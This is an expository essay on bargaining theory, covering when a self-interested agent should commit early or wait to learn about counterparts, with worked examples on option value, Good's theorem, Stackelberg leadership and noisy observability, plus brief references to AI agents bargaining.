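# Committing Early or Waiting: Option Value for a Bargainer Who Does Not Know Its Counterparts

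## Why an agent might bind itself, and why the timing matters

Game theorists use the word bargaining for any attempt to settle who gets how much of something that several parties want. Examples include house sales, wage negotiations, lawsuit settlements and border disputes. The parties all want a deal, since many deals would leave every one of them better off than a breakdown would, but they disagree about which deal it should be. Each party also has to decide when to fix its demand. It can commit irrevocably while it knows little about the other side, or wait until it knows whom it is dealing with.

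Suppose an agent and its counterpart have 100 units to divide. Each may demand 30, 50 or 70. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each party gets what it demanded and anything left over goes to waste. If they add up to more, the demands are incompatible, the parties end up in conflict, and both get 0. The table gives the agent's units first and the counterpart's second.

| | Counterpart demands 30 | Counterpart demands 50 | Counterpart demands 70 |
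|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent demands 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Agent demands 50** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent demands 70** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The agent's best demand depends on what its counterpart demands. Against 30 it should demand 70, against 50 it should demand 50, and against 70 it should demand 30, because 30 is better than nothing. The same is true for the counterpart. That leaves three divisions (70 to 30, 50 to 50 and 30 to 70) at which neither party could do better by changing only its own demand. Game theorists call each of these a Nash equilibrium, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the parties will reach. An even split may seem obvious, but a party that expects to get 70 has no selfish reason to accept 50. Its expectation depends on what it thinks the other will accept, which depends on what the other thinks of it.

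### Strength from having fewer options

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, looked for a way out of this regress in tactics by which a bargainer deliberately destroys its own freedom to concede. "The power to constrain an adversary", he wrote, "may depend on the power to bind oneself." He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then saw it used during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

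His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. If he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all, so he would walk away. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house, and the buyer gets his price if the house is worth less than that to the seller.

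A commitment is a step by which an agent removes its own later freedom to act otherwise. To influence the other side, it must be credible, meaning that the other side can verify it and has reason to believe it. A buyer whose bet the seller never learns about gives up flexibility and gains nothing. The commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling noted that the buyer's bet in his own example could be undone. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the third party accepts, the haggling starts again. The pure case is an irrevocable commitment, which nobody can undo.

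The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry points out that a lone decision-maker can never be worse off for having more options, since she can ignore the bad ones, so she has no reason to bind herself. Other players, however, will plan around her options, so giving one up can help her. The entry's example is a landowner who threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant next to a neighbour unless the neighbour sells. The threat alone is not credible, because the plant would hurt the landowner too. He then signs a contract to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that applies only if he can double the size of his lot. Now he has to build unless the neighbour sells, which gives the neighbour a reason to sell.

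In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling observed that the power to commit amounts to the power to move first. Suppose the agent locks in a demand of 70 and the counterpart, still free to choose, learns of it. The counterpart can now get either 30 or 0, so it takes 30. Moving first helps here because both sides want to avoid conflict, and the commitment leaves it to the counterpart to avoid it. Moving first never helps fully informed and rational players in a game of pure opposition, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Schelling added that the committed party, unlike the winner of a foot race, wins only if the other party, over whom it has no direct control, finds it best to give way.

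A second example in the 1956 essay shows how timing can spoil the tactic. In an imagined society, the words "cross my heart" make an offer final. If each side knows the other's limits, whoever speaks first wins. But if they bargain by post and the oath takes force on signature, one party may sign an offer while a conflicting one from the other is already on its way. The sale then fails, even though many prices would have suited both. Schelling noticed that a party known to be out of reach may have an advantage, since no news of the other's commitment can deter it from making its own.

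He also thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. Most methods are ambiguous, uncertain or only occasionally available. That is one reason recent writing on the subject so often discusses AI systems. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways these systems might commit better than people can, for instance by reading each other's source code or by building a much more powerful arbitrator to vouch for their intentions. Leskelä doubts that any of this will be easy, because systems built with present methods may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are. Credible commitments can hold peaceful agreements together, but they also make threats more effective.

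### Chicken

The crossed letters resemble a well-known game. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. A driver does best by keeping going while the other swerves. Next best is for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and a crash is worst of all. In the same units as before, the payoffs might be these:

| | Counterpart swerves | Counterpart keeps going |
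|---|---|---|
| **Agent swerves** | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| **Agent keeps going** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

Driving straight on corresponds to demanding 70, and swerving to demanding 30, except that two drivers who both swerve get 50 each, while two parties who both demand 30 leave 40 units unclaimed. Schelling's committed driver has sped up so much that he can no longer stop. If the other driver realises this in time, she has to yield. Schelling used a term from accident law for this, saying that it leaves the other party the "last clear chance" to prevent the crash. If both drivers have sped up too much to stop, neither can prevent it.

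A driver who cannot see whether the other has sped up has to rely on her estimate of the probability *p* that the other will keep going. Swerving is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 30*p*, or 50 − 20*p*, and keeping going is worth 70(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 0.4, so she should keep going if her estimate is lower than that. There is also an equilibrium in which each driver keeps going with a probability of exactly 40%. They then crash 16% of the time and average 42 units each, less than the 50 each would get if both swerved.

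The outcome can be much worse than that. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, analyzes a game similar to Chicken in which two rivals can each claim an asset worth *V* or defer. If both claim, they fight and each loses *c*. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*). In Myerson's example, *V* is 99 and *c* is 1, so each claims 99% of the time. Because a fight brings such a small loss, both sides risk it so often that they fight in about 98% of cases, and each side's expected gain is exactly zero.

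### Why enforceable promises are not enough

The Prisoner's Dilemma looks similar but is a different problem. In Myerson's version, two players get 30 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive, but a player who is aggressive towards a friendly one gets 50 and leaves the other with 0. Each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, so both end up with 20, even though they agree that mutual friendliness would be better. They could solve the dilemma with an enforceable promise, in which each binds itself to be friendly on condition that the other does the same.

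That remedy does not solve a bargaining problem. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.) The division of 100 units fits this definition because 70 to 30, 50 to 50 and 30 to 70 are all efficient, and the parties rank them in opposite orders. Both parties would be willing to sign an enforceable contract, but they would prefer different ones.

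They cannot always rely on fairness either. In a symmetric case like the 100 units, an even split is a natural place to meet. But Stastny and colleagues also describe a game with two efficient equilibria, one worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and one worth 2 to each. The first gives the larger total, while the second gives more to the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between them gives the highest product of the two players' expected payoffs, which is also a respectable standard of fairness. So two parties who both sincerely want to be fair can still make incompatible commitments if they commit separately.

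### What the parties do not know

Sensible parties sometimes end in conflict even when there was a deal both would have preferred, partly because each may not know the other's strength or preferences, such as how likely it is to win a fight or how much it minds a breakdown. Economists call this private information. It is hard to convey by talking, because a party could make the same claim if it were false. Schelling gives the example of a prisoner whose captors torture him for secrets he does not have. He badly wants them to know the truth but cannot make them believe it.

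Conflict can still happen without any of that ignorance. The two letter-writers may know to the dollar what the house is worth to each other, but neither knows whether the other has already signed. In the June 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni isolates this uncertainty by assuming the agents have no private information. Before bargaining starts, each of the model's two AI agents can commit itself fully or partly, seek or avoid information about the other's commitments, or spend the time preparing. If one then locks in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, talks fail and each carries out whatever it had resolved to do in that case.

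This uncertainty about commitments matters more for timing than private information does, because committing early may well change what a counterpart goes on to demand, but it will not make the counterpart weaker or change what it wants.

Uncertainty also means that a choice can be judged in two ways. It is optimal ex ante if it was the best choice given what the agent knew at the time, and optimal ex post if it turned out better than the alternatives. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* applies this distinction to the common argument that very intelligent agents will avoid conflict because it is wasteful. Conflict is wasteful ex post, but the agents who end up in it may still have chosen optimally ex ante.

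Suppose the agent must choose now and thinks it 60% likely that the counterpart will demand 30, 20% likely that it will demand 50, and 20% likely that it will demand 70. Demanding 30 always succeeds and yields 30. Demanding 50 succeeds 80% of the time and yields 40 on average. Demanding 70 succeeds 60% of the time and yields 42 on average, so it is the best choice. If the counterpart has the same beliefs about the agent, it also demands 70, and both get 0. Neither miscalculated, but each would have done better with any demand compatible with the other's.

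Each agent in this pairing wrongly believed that the other would probably ask for little, but accurate beliefs do not remove the danger. The drivers who keep going 40% of the time are exactly right about each other, and they still crash about one time in six. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and objects only to treating their intelligence as a guarantee that they will.

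### Now or later

The agent considered here cares only about how many units it ends up with. It has no moral objection to demanding 70, and it will settle for 50 or 30 exactly when it expects to end up with more by doing so. A kinder agent might hold off to avoid hurting anyone, but this one has reason to hold off only if it expects that to increase its own total.

Whether an agent should bind itself now or keep its choice open depends largely on its counterpart. A responsive counterpart learns of an existing commitment and chooses its best reply, so a visible commitment to 70 earns the agent 70. A fixed counterpart makes the same demand whatever the agent does. If that demand is 50, committing to 70 earns the agent nothing, while an agent that had waited to learn the demand could have matched it and taken 50. The option value of waiting is the expected gain from choosing a demand after learning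 about the counterpart instead of before.

DiGiovanni's *Responses* points out that an agent that resolves its uncertainty before making a demand loses the chance to influence the bargain by committing. Worse, a counterpart that expects the agent to wait can commit to demanding 70 in the meantime, and the agent then has to choose between 30 and nothing. If both parties expect this, each has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has done.

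## What waiting is worth against a counterpart that will not change

Against a fixed counterpart, the agent's timing affects only how much it knows when it chooses. Neither committing early nor waiting will change the counterpart's demand, so the agent has no reason to hurry. A shop with posted prices is a fixed counterpart, and so is a bargainer who has already made an irrevocable commitment but has not yet told anyone.

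In the same 100-unit example, suppose the agent thinks the counterpart is 20% likely to demand 30, 50% likely to demand 50, and 30% likely to demand 70. The table gives the agent's units in each case and its average over all three.

| | Counterpart demands 30 (20%) | Counterpart demands 50 (50%) | Counterpart demands 70 (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit to 30 now** | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
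| **Commit to 50 now** | 50 | 50 | 0 | 35 |
| **Commit to 70 now** | 70 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| **Wait, then choose** | 70 | 50 | 30 | 48 |

The best early commitment is 50, which yields 35 units on average. An agent that waits to learn the counterpart's demand before making its own averages 48, so waiting is worth 13 units. Of these, 4 come from the chance of meeting a counterpart that demands only 30, since the agent then gets 70 instead of 50. The other 9 come from the chance of meeting one that demands 70, since a commitment to 50 would then end in conflict, while an agent that waited takes the remaining 30.

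In general, write *u*(*d*, *t*) for what the agent gets when it demands *d* and the counterpart demands *t*, and E for the average over *t*, weighted by the agent's probabilities. The option value of waiting is then:

E[max over *d* of *u*(*d*, *t*)] − max over *d* of E[*u*(*d*, *t*)]

In the first term, the agent picks the best demand for each *t* and then takes the average, which gives 48. In the second, it must use a single demand *d* for every *t*, so it takes the average for each *d* and picks the highest, which gives 35.

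The same subtraction works for any early commitment. Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, call the result the brittleness of a choice, meaning how far it falls short, on average, of what a fully informed agent would get. Committing to 30 has a brittleness of 18, committing to 50 has 13, and committing to 70 has 34. The choice with the highest expected value is always the least brittle, because each choice's expected value is subtracted from the same 48.

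They also propose a second measure, which averages over all the values an uncertain probability might take. Suppose the chance of a 70 demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, while the other two demands keep their ratio of 2 to 5. Compared with an agent that knew the true chance, an agent that commits to 50 loses 9 units on average, and one that commits to 30 loses 4. An agent this unsure would prefer 30 on ordinary expected value anyway, so I would not read the second measure as a rival rule.

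The choice of 50 is sensitive to the 30% estimate. If the chance of a 70 demand is above 40%, committing to 30 is better.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

An agent that has learned its counterpart's demand can still make the demand it would have committed to earlier. It therefore does at least as well in every case, and at least as well on average, so the option value cannot be negative here. This argument is the core of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967.

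Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, retold in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows about the race. On the theory Ayer was attacking, a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, so both figures are equally correct. The puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the second.

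Good replied that an agent who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by making a free observation before it chooses. It expects to gain unless the same act would be best whatever it observed. Torsell finds a close forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s and left it unpublished.

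The exception matters in bargaining because a lot of news about a counterpart doesn't change the agent's best demand. A rumour that could only move the chance of a 70 demand to 25% or 35% would be worth nothing to this agent, since 50 would remain its best demand either way.

Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when the news settles nothing for certain and only shifts the agent's probabilities, provided the agent regards the shift as genuine learning. In that case, its probabilities today equal the average of the ones it expects to hold afterwards. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for an agent that refines its values as well as its beliefs. So an agent might also gain by using a delay to work out how much it would mind a breakdown in bargaining.

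### Choices that nobody can undo

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper the same year, tied the value of information to irreversible choices. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with a planner who can develop a piece of land now or preserve it for the time being. Development cannot be undone, but if she preserves the land, she can still develop it in the next period, when she will know what each use is worth.

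A planner who plugs in today's average estimate of future benefits leaves out the value of being able to choose later, and so undervalues preservation. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had done this. The omitted value, which economists call quasi-option value, is the average of the maxima minus the maximum of the averages, as in the bargaining example. It does not depend on risk aversion. A planner who cares only about averages still has a reason to wait, and so does an agent that cares only about its expected units.

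Firms face a similar choice when they invest. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. The firm should therefore wait, even though the factory looks profitable today. Building gives up the option to wait, and Pindyck counts the value of that option as part of the factory's cost.

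The $86 gain is what remains after subtracting the cost of delay. If the firm waited a year and then built the factory whatever the price, the plan would be worth about $273. The delay by itself therefore costs about $27, and the information is worth nearly $114. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of the information from the net gain. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has already postponed the decision. The option value that Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, made standard in the study of investment is the net value of waiting, after subtracting the cost of delay. The value of learning is never negative, but the net value of waiting can be. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm would do better to build at once.

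### Slow news, wrong news and costly conflict

Delay can also shrink the amount being divided. Suppose that only a fraction *s* of the 100 units survives until the agent learns the counterpart's demand, and that all the demands shrink in proportion. Waiting then yields 48*s* and committing now yields 35, so waiting is better when *s* is above about 73%. If each month of talks destroys 3% of what is left, waiting ten months is still better than committing now, but waiting eleven is worse.

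At *s* = 70%, waiting yields 33.6 units and is a mistake. An agent that waited and learned nothing would get only 24.5, so learning the demand is still worth 9.1 units, but that is less than the delay destroys. A 30% risk that the whole deal falls through in the meantime has the same effect on the average payoff.

The agent may also wait and learn nothing. If it learns the demand with probability 0.8 and otherwise falls back on 50, waiting yields 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 35 = 45.4, and the option is worth 10.4.

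Wrong news does more damage than missing news, because the agent with the silent informant at least knew when it had no information. An unreliable informant might always name a demand, but name the right one only 80% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 10% of the time. When this informant names 50 or 70, the agent should believe it and demand 50 or 30 respectively. When it names 30, the agent should still demand 70, but this leads to conflict a third of the time, because the counterpart may want 50 or 70. Waiting now yields 41.5 units, so the option is worth 6.5, half its value with perfect information. Even so, acting on the unreliable informant leads to conflict in 11% of cases, compared with 30% for an agent that commits to 50 at the start.

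So far conflict has meant getting nothing. Wars, strikes and lawsuits usually leave the parties worse off than that, so suppose the agent also loses *c* units in a conflict. Committing to 50 then yields 35 − 0.3*c* on average. Waiting still yields 48, because a fully informed agent never ends up in conflict in this game. The option to wait is therefore worth 13 + 0.3*c*.

The value of waiting stops growing once *c* exceeds about 16.7. An agent that has to commit early can secure 30 units by asking for no more than that, and above this point it prefers doing so to gambling on 50. The option is then worth 48 − 30, or 18, however bad conflict becomes. Since the agent can already avoid conflict by asking for 30, it waits only to find out whether it can ask for more.

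That ceiling disappears if no demand is safe. Suppose the two demands must add up to exactly 100, as when both parties have to sign the same contract, so that asking for too little leads to conflict just as asking for too much does. The best early commitment is still 50, but it succeeds only half the time and yields 25 − 0.5*c*. Waiting still yields 48, so the option is worth 23 + 0.5*c*. When *c* is 100, it is worth 73 units, four times the old ceiling.

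Two things limit this growth. First, the agent may be able to leave the resource alone, which is one of the outside options in DiGiovanni's model of bargaining. If its counterpart lets it go, it can get 0 that way, and waiting is then worth at most 48. Second, some counterparts may fight whatever the agent asks for. Waiting can't help the agent avoid that conflict, so it suffers the same loss either way, and the loss cancels out of the subtraction.

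### Where the calculation breaks down

Waiting is worth 13 units only because the early commitment is hard to undo. If the agent could commit to 50, learn the counterpart's demand and switch without penalty, it would lose nothing by committing early, and the option to wait would be worthless. If the penalty for switching is 10 units, the agent will still switch to escape a conflict or to move up from 50 to 70. Waiting saves it the penalty half of the time, so the option is worth 5 units. The option is worth the full 13 only when the penalty is 30 units or more.

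The agent also has to learn something in time and still be free to act on it. Fisher points out that these two requirements depend on each other, because being able to postpone a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker learns by waiting, and the information is valuable only if she was able to postpone. Good's proof similarly assumes that the agent can still act on what it learns, which Skyrms illustrates with an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and when it comes he is sure the match is dry because he lit it a little earlier to check. A bargainer makes the same mistake if it finds out what its counterpart will accept by making a binding offer.

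An agent can often judge in advance how hard a commitment would be to break, or when an offer expires. It has much less control over the remaining condition, that the counterpart does not react to the delay, and in real bargaining this is probably the first to fail. Next year's widget price does not depend on whether a firm has delayed building a factory, but a counterpart can notice the agent's silence before the agent has learned anything. Even for investments, Pindyck makes an exception for strategic cases, such as when a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

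A counterpart's reaction to delay can help the agent. Wickelgren, in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, studies buyers who respond slowly to show that they place a low value on the good. If the seller believes this, the delay has improved the buyer's position. But the value of waiting then comes partly from what the seller infers, so the formula for a fixed counterpart no longer measures it.

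The option to wait can change what the other side offers. Suppose a buyer offers a fixed price for an asset whose value may change overnight. The seller can wait until morning, then accept if the value has fallen and refuse if it has risen, so the offer gives the seller a free option. *Option Values and Bargaining Delays* (Avery and Zemsky, 1994) analyzes bargaining of this kind between parties who have the same information about the asset. In its model, patient parties do best to make conservative offers, which keep the option's value low, and the other side rejects those offers when the asset's value rises. Agreement therefore comes late even though neither party has private information. In other equilibria, many rounds pass before anyone makes a serious offer, and in a limiting case the delay can become arbitrarily long and the payoffs arbitrarily small.

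Good's theorem does not cover such cases, because it assumes that observing leaves the situation unchanged. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reliable predictor who puts less money into a pair of boxes if she expects the chooser to look out of the window first. The weather has no bearing on the boxes, and looking is free, but Schwarz argues that the chooser should prefer not to look.

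In the bargaining example, if a counterpart answered any delay by demanding 70, waiting would earn the agent only 30 units, less than the 35 it expected from committing to 50 at the start. If the same counterpart would also give way to an early commitment, committing early could earn the agent considerably more than 35.

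## When committing early still pays

If the counterpart gives way to commitments, an agent may do better by committing before it knows much. For this to work, the counterpart must learn of the commitment while it is still free to choose its own demand, believe that the commitment will hold, and then give its best reply. In the 100-unit example, the best reply to a commitment to 70 units is to take the remaining 30.

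If any of these steps fails, the agent has given up its flexibility for nothing. In the case of Schelling's crossed letters, the second step fails because neither writer learns of the other's oath in time. A counterpart that suspects a hidden escape clause doesn't believe the commitment. A counterpart that would rather both sides get nothing than accept 30 units won't give way, even if it clearly understands its position.

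### The leader's advantage

The standard model comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in the 1930s that a firm gains by committing to an output before its rival chooses one. *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) uses a simple version in which two firms sell the same product at a price of 30 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If the firms choose their outputs at the same time, each makes 8 units and earns 64, which economists call the Cournot outcome.

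Now let one firm, the leader, commit first. If it makes *q* units, the other firm, the follower, earns most by making 12 − *q*/2. Each extra unit from the leader therefore cuts the follower's output by half a unit. The leader's profit is *q*(12 − *q*/2), which is highest when *q* is 12. The follower then makes 6 units and earns 36, while the leader earns 72.

The leader needs an irrevocable commitment to get this result. Once the follower has settled on 6 units, the leader could raise its profit to 81 by cutting back from 12 units to 9. A follower that expected the cutback would make more than 6, and the leader's advantage would shrink. In the 100-unit example, by contrast, the agent would want to back down only if the counterpart did not give way. If the counterpart asks for 30, 70 is already the agent's best demand.

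Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives an even smaller game in which announcing an intention achieves nothing. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Counterpart plays Left | Counterpart plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Agent plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the agent whatever the counterpart does. The counterpart knows this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the agent could commit to Down, the counterpart would play Right and the agent would get 2. If the agent only promised to play Down, the counterpart would ignore the promise, because the agent would switch to Up to gain the extra unit.

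The agent can do even better by committing to choose randomly, playing Up with 49% probability and Down with 51%. The counterpart still prefers Right, and the agent averages 2.49. The counterpart must know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw, since it would play Left if it knew the agent had drawn Up.

Lotteries also matter for the general result. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compare a leader that can commit to any lottery over its actions with the same player in simultaneous play. They prove that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as the ones it could get in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, give the main reason. A leader can always commit to its own part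 in whichever equilibrium it likes best, and the counterpart's part in that equilibrium is then a best reply. (They assume that a counterpart with several equally good replies picks the one that suits the leader.)

A leader that can commit only to a specific action has no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who visibly commits to rock loses to paper, while one who commits to choosing at random breaks even on average.

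The theorem compares leading only with moving at the same time, and in some games following is better than either. It also assumes that the leader knows how the counterpart will reply, whereas an agent deciding whether to wait may face a counterpart that has already fixed its demand.

### What the counterpart can see

Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the follower observes can remove the leader's advantage. Suppose the follower is certain that the leader will make 12 units. It then receives a report of the leader's output that is right 99% of the time, though any report is possible whatever the leader does. The follower would dismiss a report of 9 as an error, so it makes 6 units whatever the report. But then the leader can cut back to 9 and earn 81 without any reaction, so the follower was wrong to expect 12. The follower's expectation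 can be correct only if it expects 8, the Cournot quantity, because the leader then gains nothing by making a different amount.

This reasoning covers only equilibria in which neither side randomizes. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomize, and that its outcome is close to Stackelberg's when the noise is small. A follower that is not certain what the leader will do has a reason to act on the report, so the leader regains its influence. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that in games with more players, barring coincidences in the payoffs, slight noise always leaves some equilibrium close to one that exists without noise, though not necessarily the one the leader would like.

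The type of noise also matters. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, analyze reports that can be off by only a limited amount. If a follower expects the leader to produce 8 units but gets a report close to 12, it knows the leader did not produce 8, because the error cannot be that large. Its best reply is then close to 6. They prove that if the margin of error is small enough, the leader gets nearly its full advantage in every equilibrium in which the follower also replies sensibly to surprising reports. A commitment is therefore much safer when it leaves evidence that an uncommitted agent could not have produced than when the counterpart knows of it only by rumour.

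A counterpart may also choose not to observe the commitment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it could not observe the leader. A follower that is sure of what it would see has no reason to pay. Commitment regains its value if the players sometimes make mistakes. People also seem to take imperfect reports into account. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* describes a laboratory test of four versions of a game like Bagwell's, which differed in the quality of the report. Experienced players did not behave as he predicted.

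In the 100-unit example, Bagwell's argument has a milder effect. A division of 70 to 30 is already an equilibrium when both parties choose at the same time, so a counterpart that expects the agent to demand 70 will ask for 30 even if it distrusts all reports. But 50 to 50 and 30 to 70 are also equilibria. If the counterpart firmly expects the agent to demand 50, it may dismiss a true report of 70 as an error, and the two end up in conflict. With noisy reports, the agent can therefore no longer choose among the equilibria by committing, though the one it prefers is still possible.

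Sometimes the counterpart can see only part of a commitment. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a game in which the leader has four actions. The leader gets 2 without any commitment and can get 6.5 by committing to choose between two of the actions with equal probability. If the counterpart can tell only which of two pairs the action came from, the leader can get at most 3.5, because within each pair the leader will pick whichever action suits it. A bargainer is in a similar position if it can show the counterpart a signed contract but cannot prove that it has no side agreement.

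### A mixture of counterparts

An agent that does not know its counterparts has to allow for both counterparts that give way and counterparts that don't. Suppose a share *r* of counterparts is responsive, meaning that they accept whatever an existing commitment leaves them but demand 70 from an agent that has not committed. The rest are fixed. As before, 20% of them demand 30, 50% demand 50 and 30% demand 70. Assume for now that responsive counterparts always notice a commitment.

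If the agent waits, it gets 30 from a responsive counterpart and an average of 48 from a fixed one, so its overall average is 48 − 18*r*. If it commits to 50, those figures are 50 and 35, and the overall average is 35 + 15*r*. If it commits to 70, they are 70 and 14, and the overall average is 14 + 56*r*. Committing to 30 yields 30 in every case, so it is never better than waiting.

| Share of responsive counterparts | Wait | Commit to 50 | Commit to 70 |
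|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 44.4 | 38.0 | 25.2 |
| **45%** | 39.9 | 41.8 | 39.2 |
| **70%** | 35.4 | 45.5 | 53.2 |

The agent should wait if *r* is below about 0.39, commit to 50 if it is between 0.39 and 0.51, and commit to 70 if it is higher. Compared with waiting, committing to 50 gains 20 units from each responsive counterpart and loses 13 on average against each fixed one, so it breaks even when *r* is 13/33. Raising the demand from 50 to 70 gains another 20 from each responsive counterpart but loses 21 against each fixed one, so that step breaks even when *r* is 21/41.

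So a moderate early demand of 50 can beat both waiting and an aggressive commitment. It gets much of what can be had from counterparts that give way, and it is compatible with the demands of 70% of the fixed ones, compared with only 20% for a demand of 70. An agent that considered only waiting and a demand of 70 would switch from one to the other when *r* is about 46%, and near that point it would get about 2 units less than it would by committing to 50. That difference is small, but committing to 50 also makes conflict less likely. When *r* is 45%, it leads to conflict 16.5% of the time, compared with 44% for a demand of 70.

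Not every mixture of counterparts has such a middle range. Suppose half of the fixed counterparts demand 70, 20% demand 50 and 30% demand 30. A commitment to 50 is compatible with only half of them, and the agent loses little more by going to 70. It should go straight from waiting to demanding 70 once *r* passes about 38%.

The agent has more reason to wait when conflict causes a loss. If conflict is worth −20 to the agent instead of 0, the two thresholds rise from 0.39 and 0.51 to about 0.49 and 0.61. The agent also has more reason to wait when counterparts may not notice its commitment. Suppose conflict is worth 0 again, but responsive counterparts notice a commitment only 80% of the time and otherwise demand 70, which leads to conflict. The middle range then almost disappears, and the agent should wait if *r* is below about 0.57 and demand 70 if it is higher. If responsive counterparts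 notice less than about 43% of the time, committing early is never worthwhile, even when every counterpart is responsive.

The agent may not know *r* either, but it can use its best estimate because all three averages are linear in *r*. Knowing which kind of counterpart it faces would help it most. At *r* = 45%, an agent that could find this out before either side committed would demand 70 from the responsive counterparts and wait with the others. It would average 57.9 units, about 16 more than its best choice yields without that knowledge.

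### Firms that choose when to commit

The responsive counterparts in this calculation never try to lead if the agent has already committed. In a 1990 economic model by Hamilton and Slutsky, which Huck and colleagues describe, both firms choose their timing. Each firm either commits to an output in the first period, without knowing what the other is doing, or waits until the second. A firm that waits then sees whether the other committed and, if so, to what output.

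Hamilton and Slutsky found three equilibria in which neither firm randomizes. In two of them, one firm commits to the leader's output and the other waits and follows. In the third, both commit immediately to the Cournot output of 8. They set the third aside because a firm that waits never does worse than one that commits to 8. If the rival also waits, both produce 8 in the second period, and if the rival has committed, the waiting firm can choose its best reply. That leaves the equilibria in which one firm leads and the other waits, but the model doesn't determine which of two identical firms leads.

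Their firms know everything about the market. *Pre-commitment and flexibility* (Spencer and Brander, 1992) added uncertainty about demand. According to the summary in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (Ruble, 2016), a firm that could lead does so if demand is fairly predictable, and gives up its lead if demand is volatile enough. In the market described earlier, suppose that the price at any given output is equally likely to be 9 higher or 9 lower than expected. A leader that commits to 12 units still averages a profit of 72. If both firms wait to learn demand and then choose simultaneously, each averages 73, because each can expand when demand is strong and cut back when it is weak. With a swing of 6 instead of 9, waiting averages only 68, so leading is better.

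Sadanand and Sadanand (1996) studied the same choice between commitment and flexibility for firms that set output, and Maggi (1996) studied it for investment. According to Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, Maggi's main finding is that when two firms start out identical, one invests early and the other waits to see how the market turns out.

Maggi's leader can also install some capacity early and add more later. Ruble shows why this matters in a version where the price of equipment is uncertain. Suppose the firm first installs only as much as a leader would want if equipment turned out to be very expensive. If equipment turns out to be cheap, the firm would have wanted at least that much anyway, and it buys more. If equipment turns out to be expensive, the early capacity makes the firm the leader. Some early commitment is therefore worthwhile unless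 the news could be so bad that nobody would want to produce at all. Spencer and Brander's leader abandons early commitment sooner because it cannot add to its early investment.

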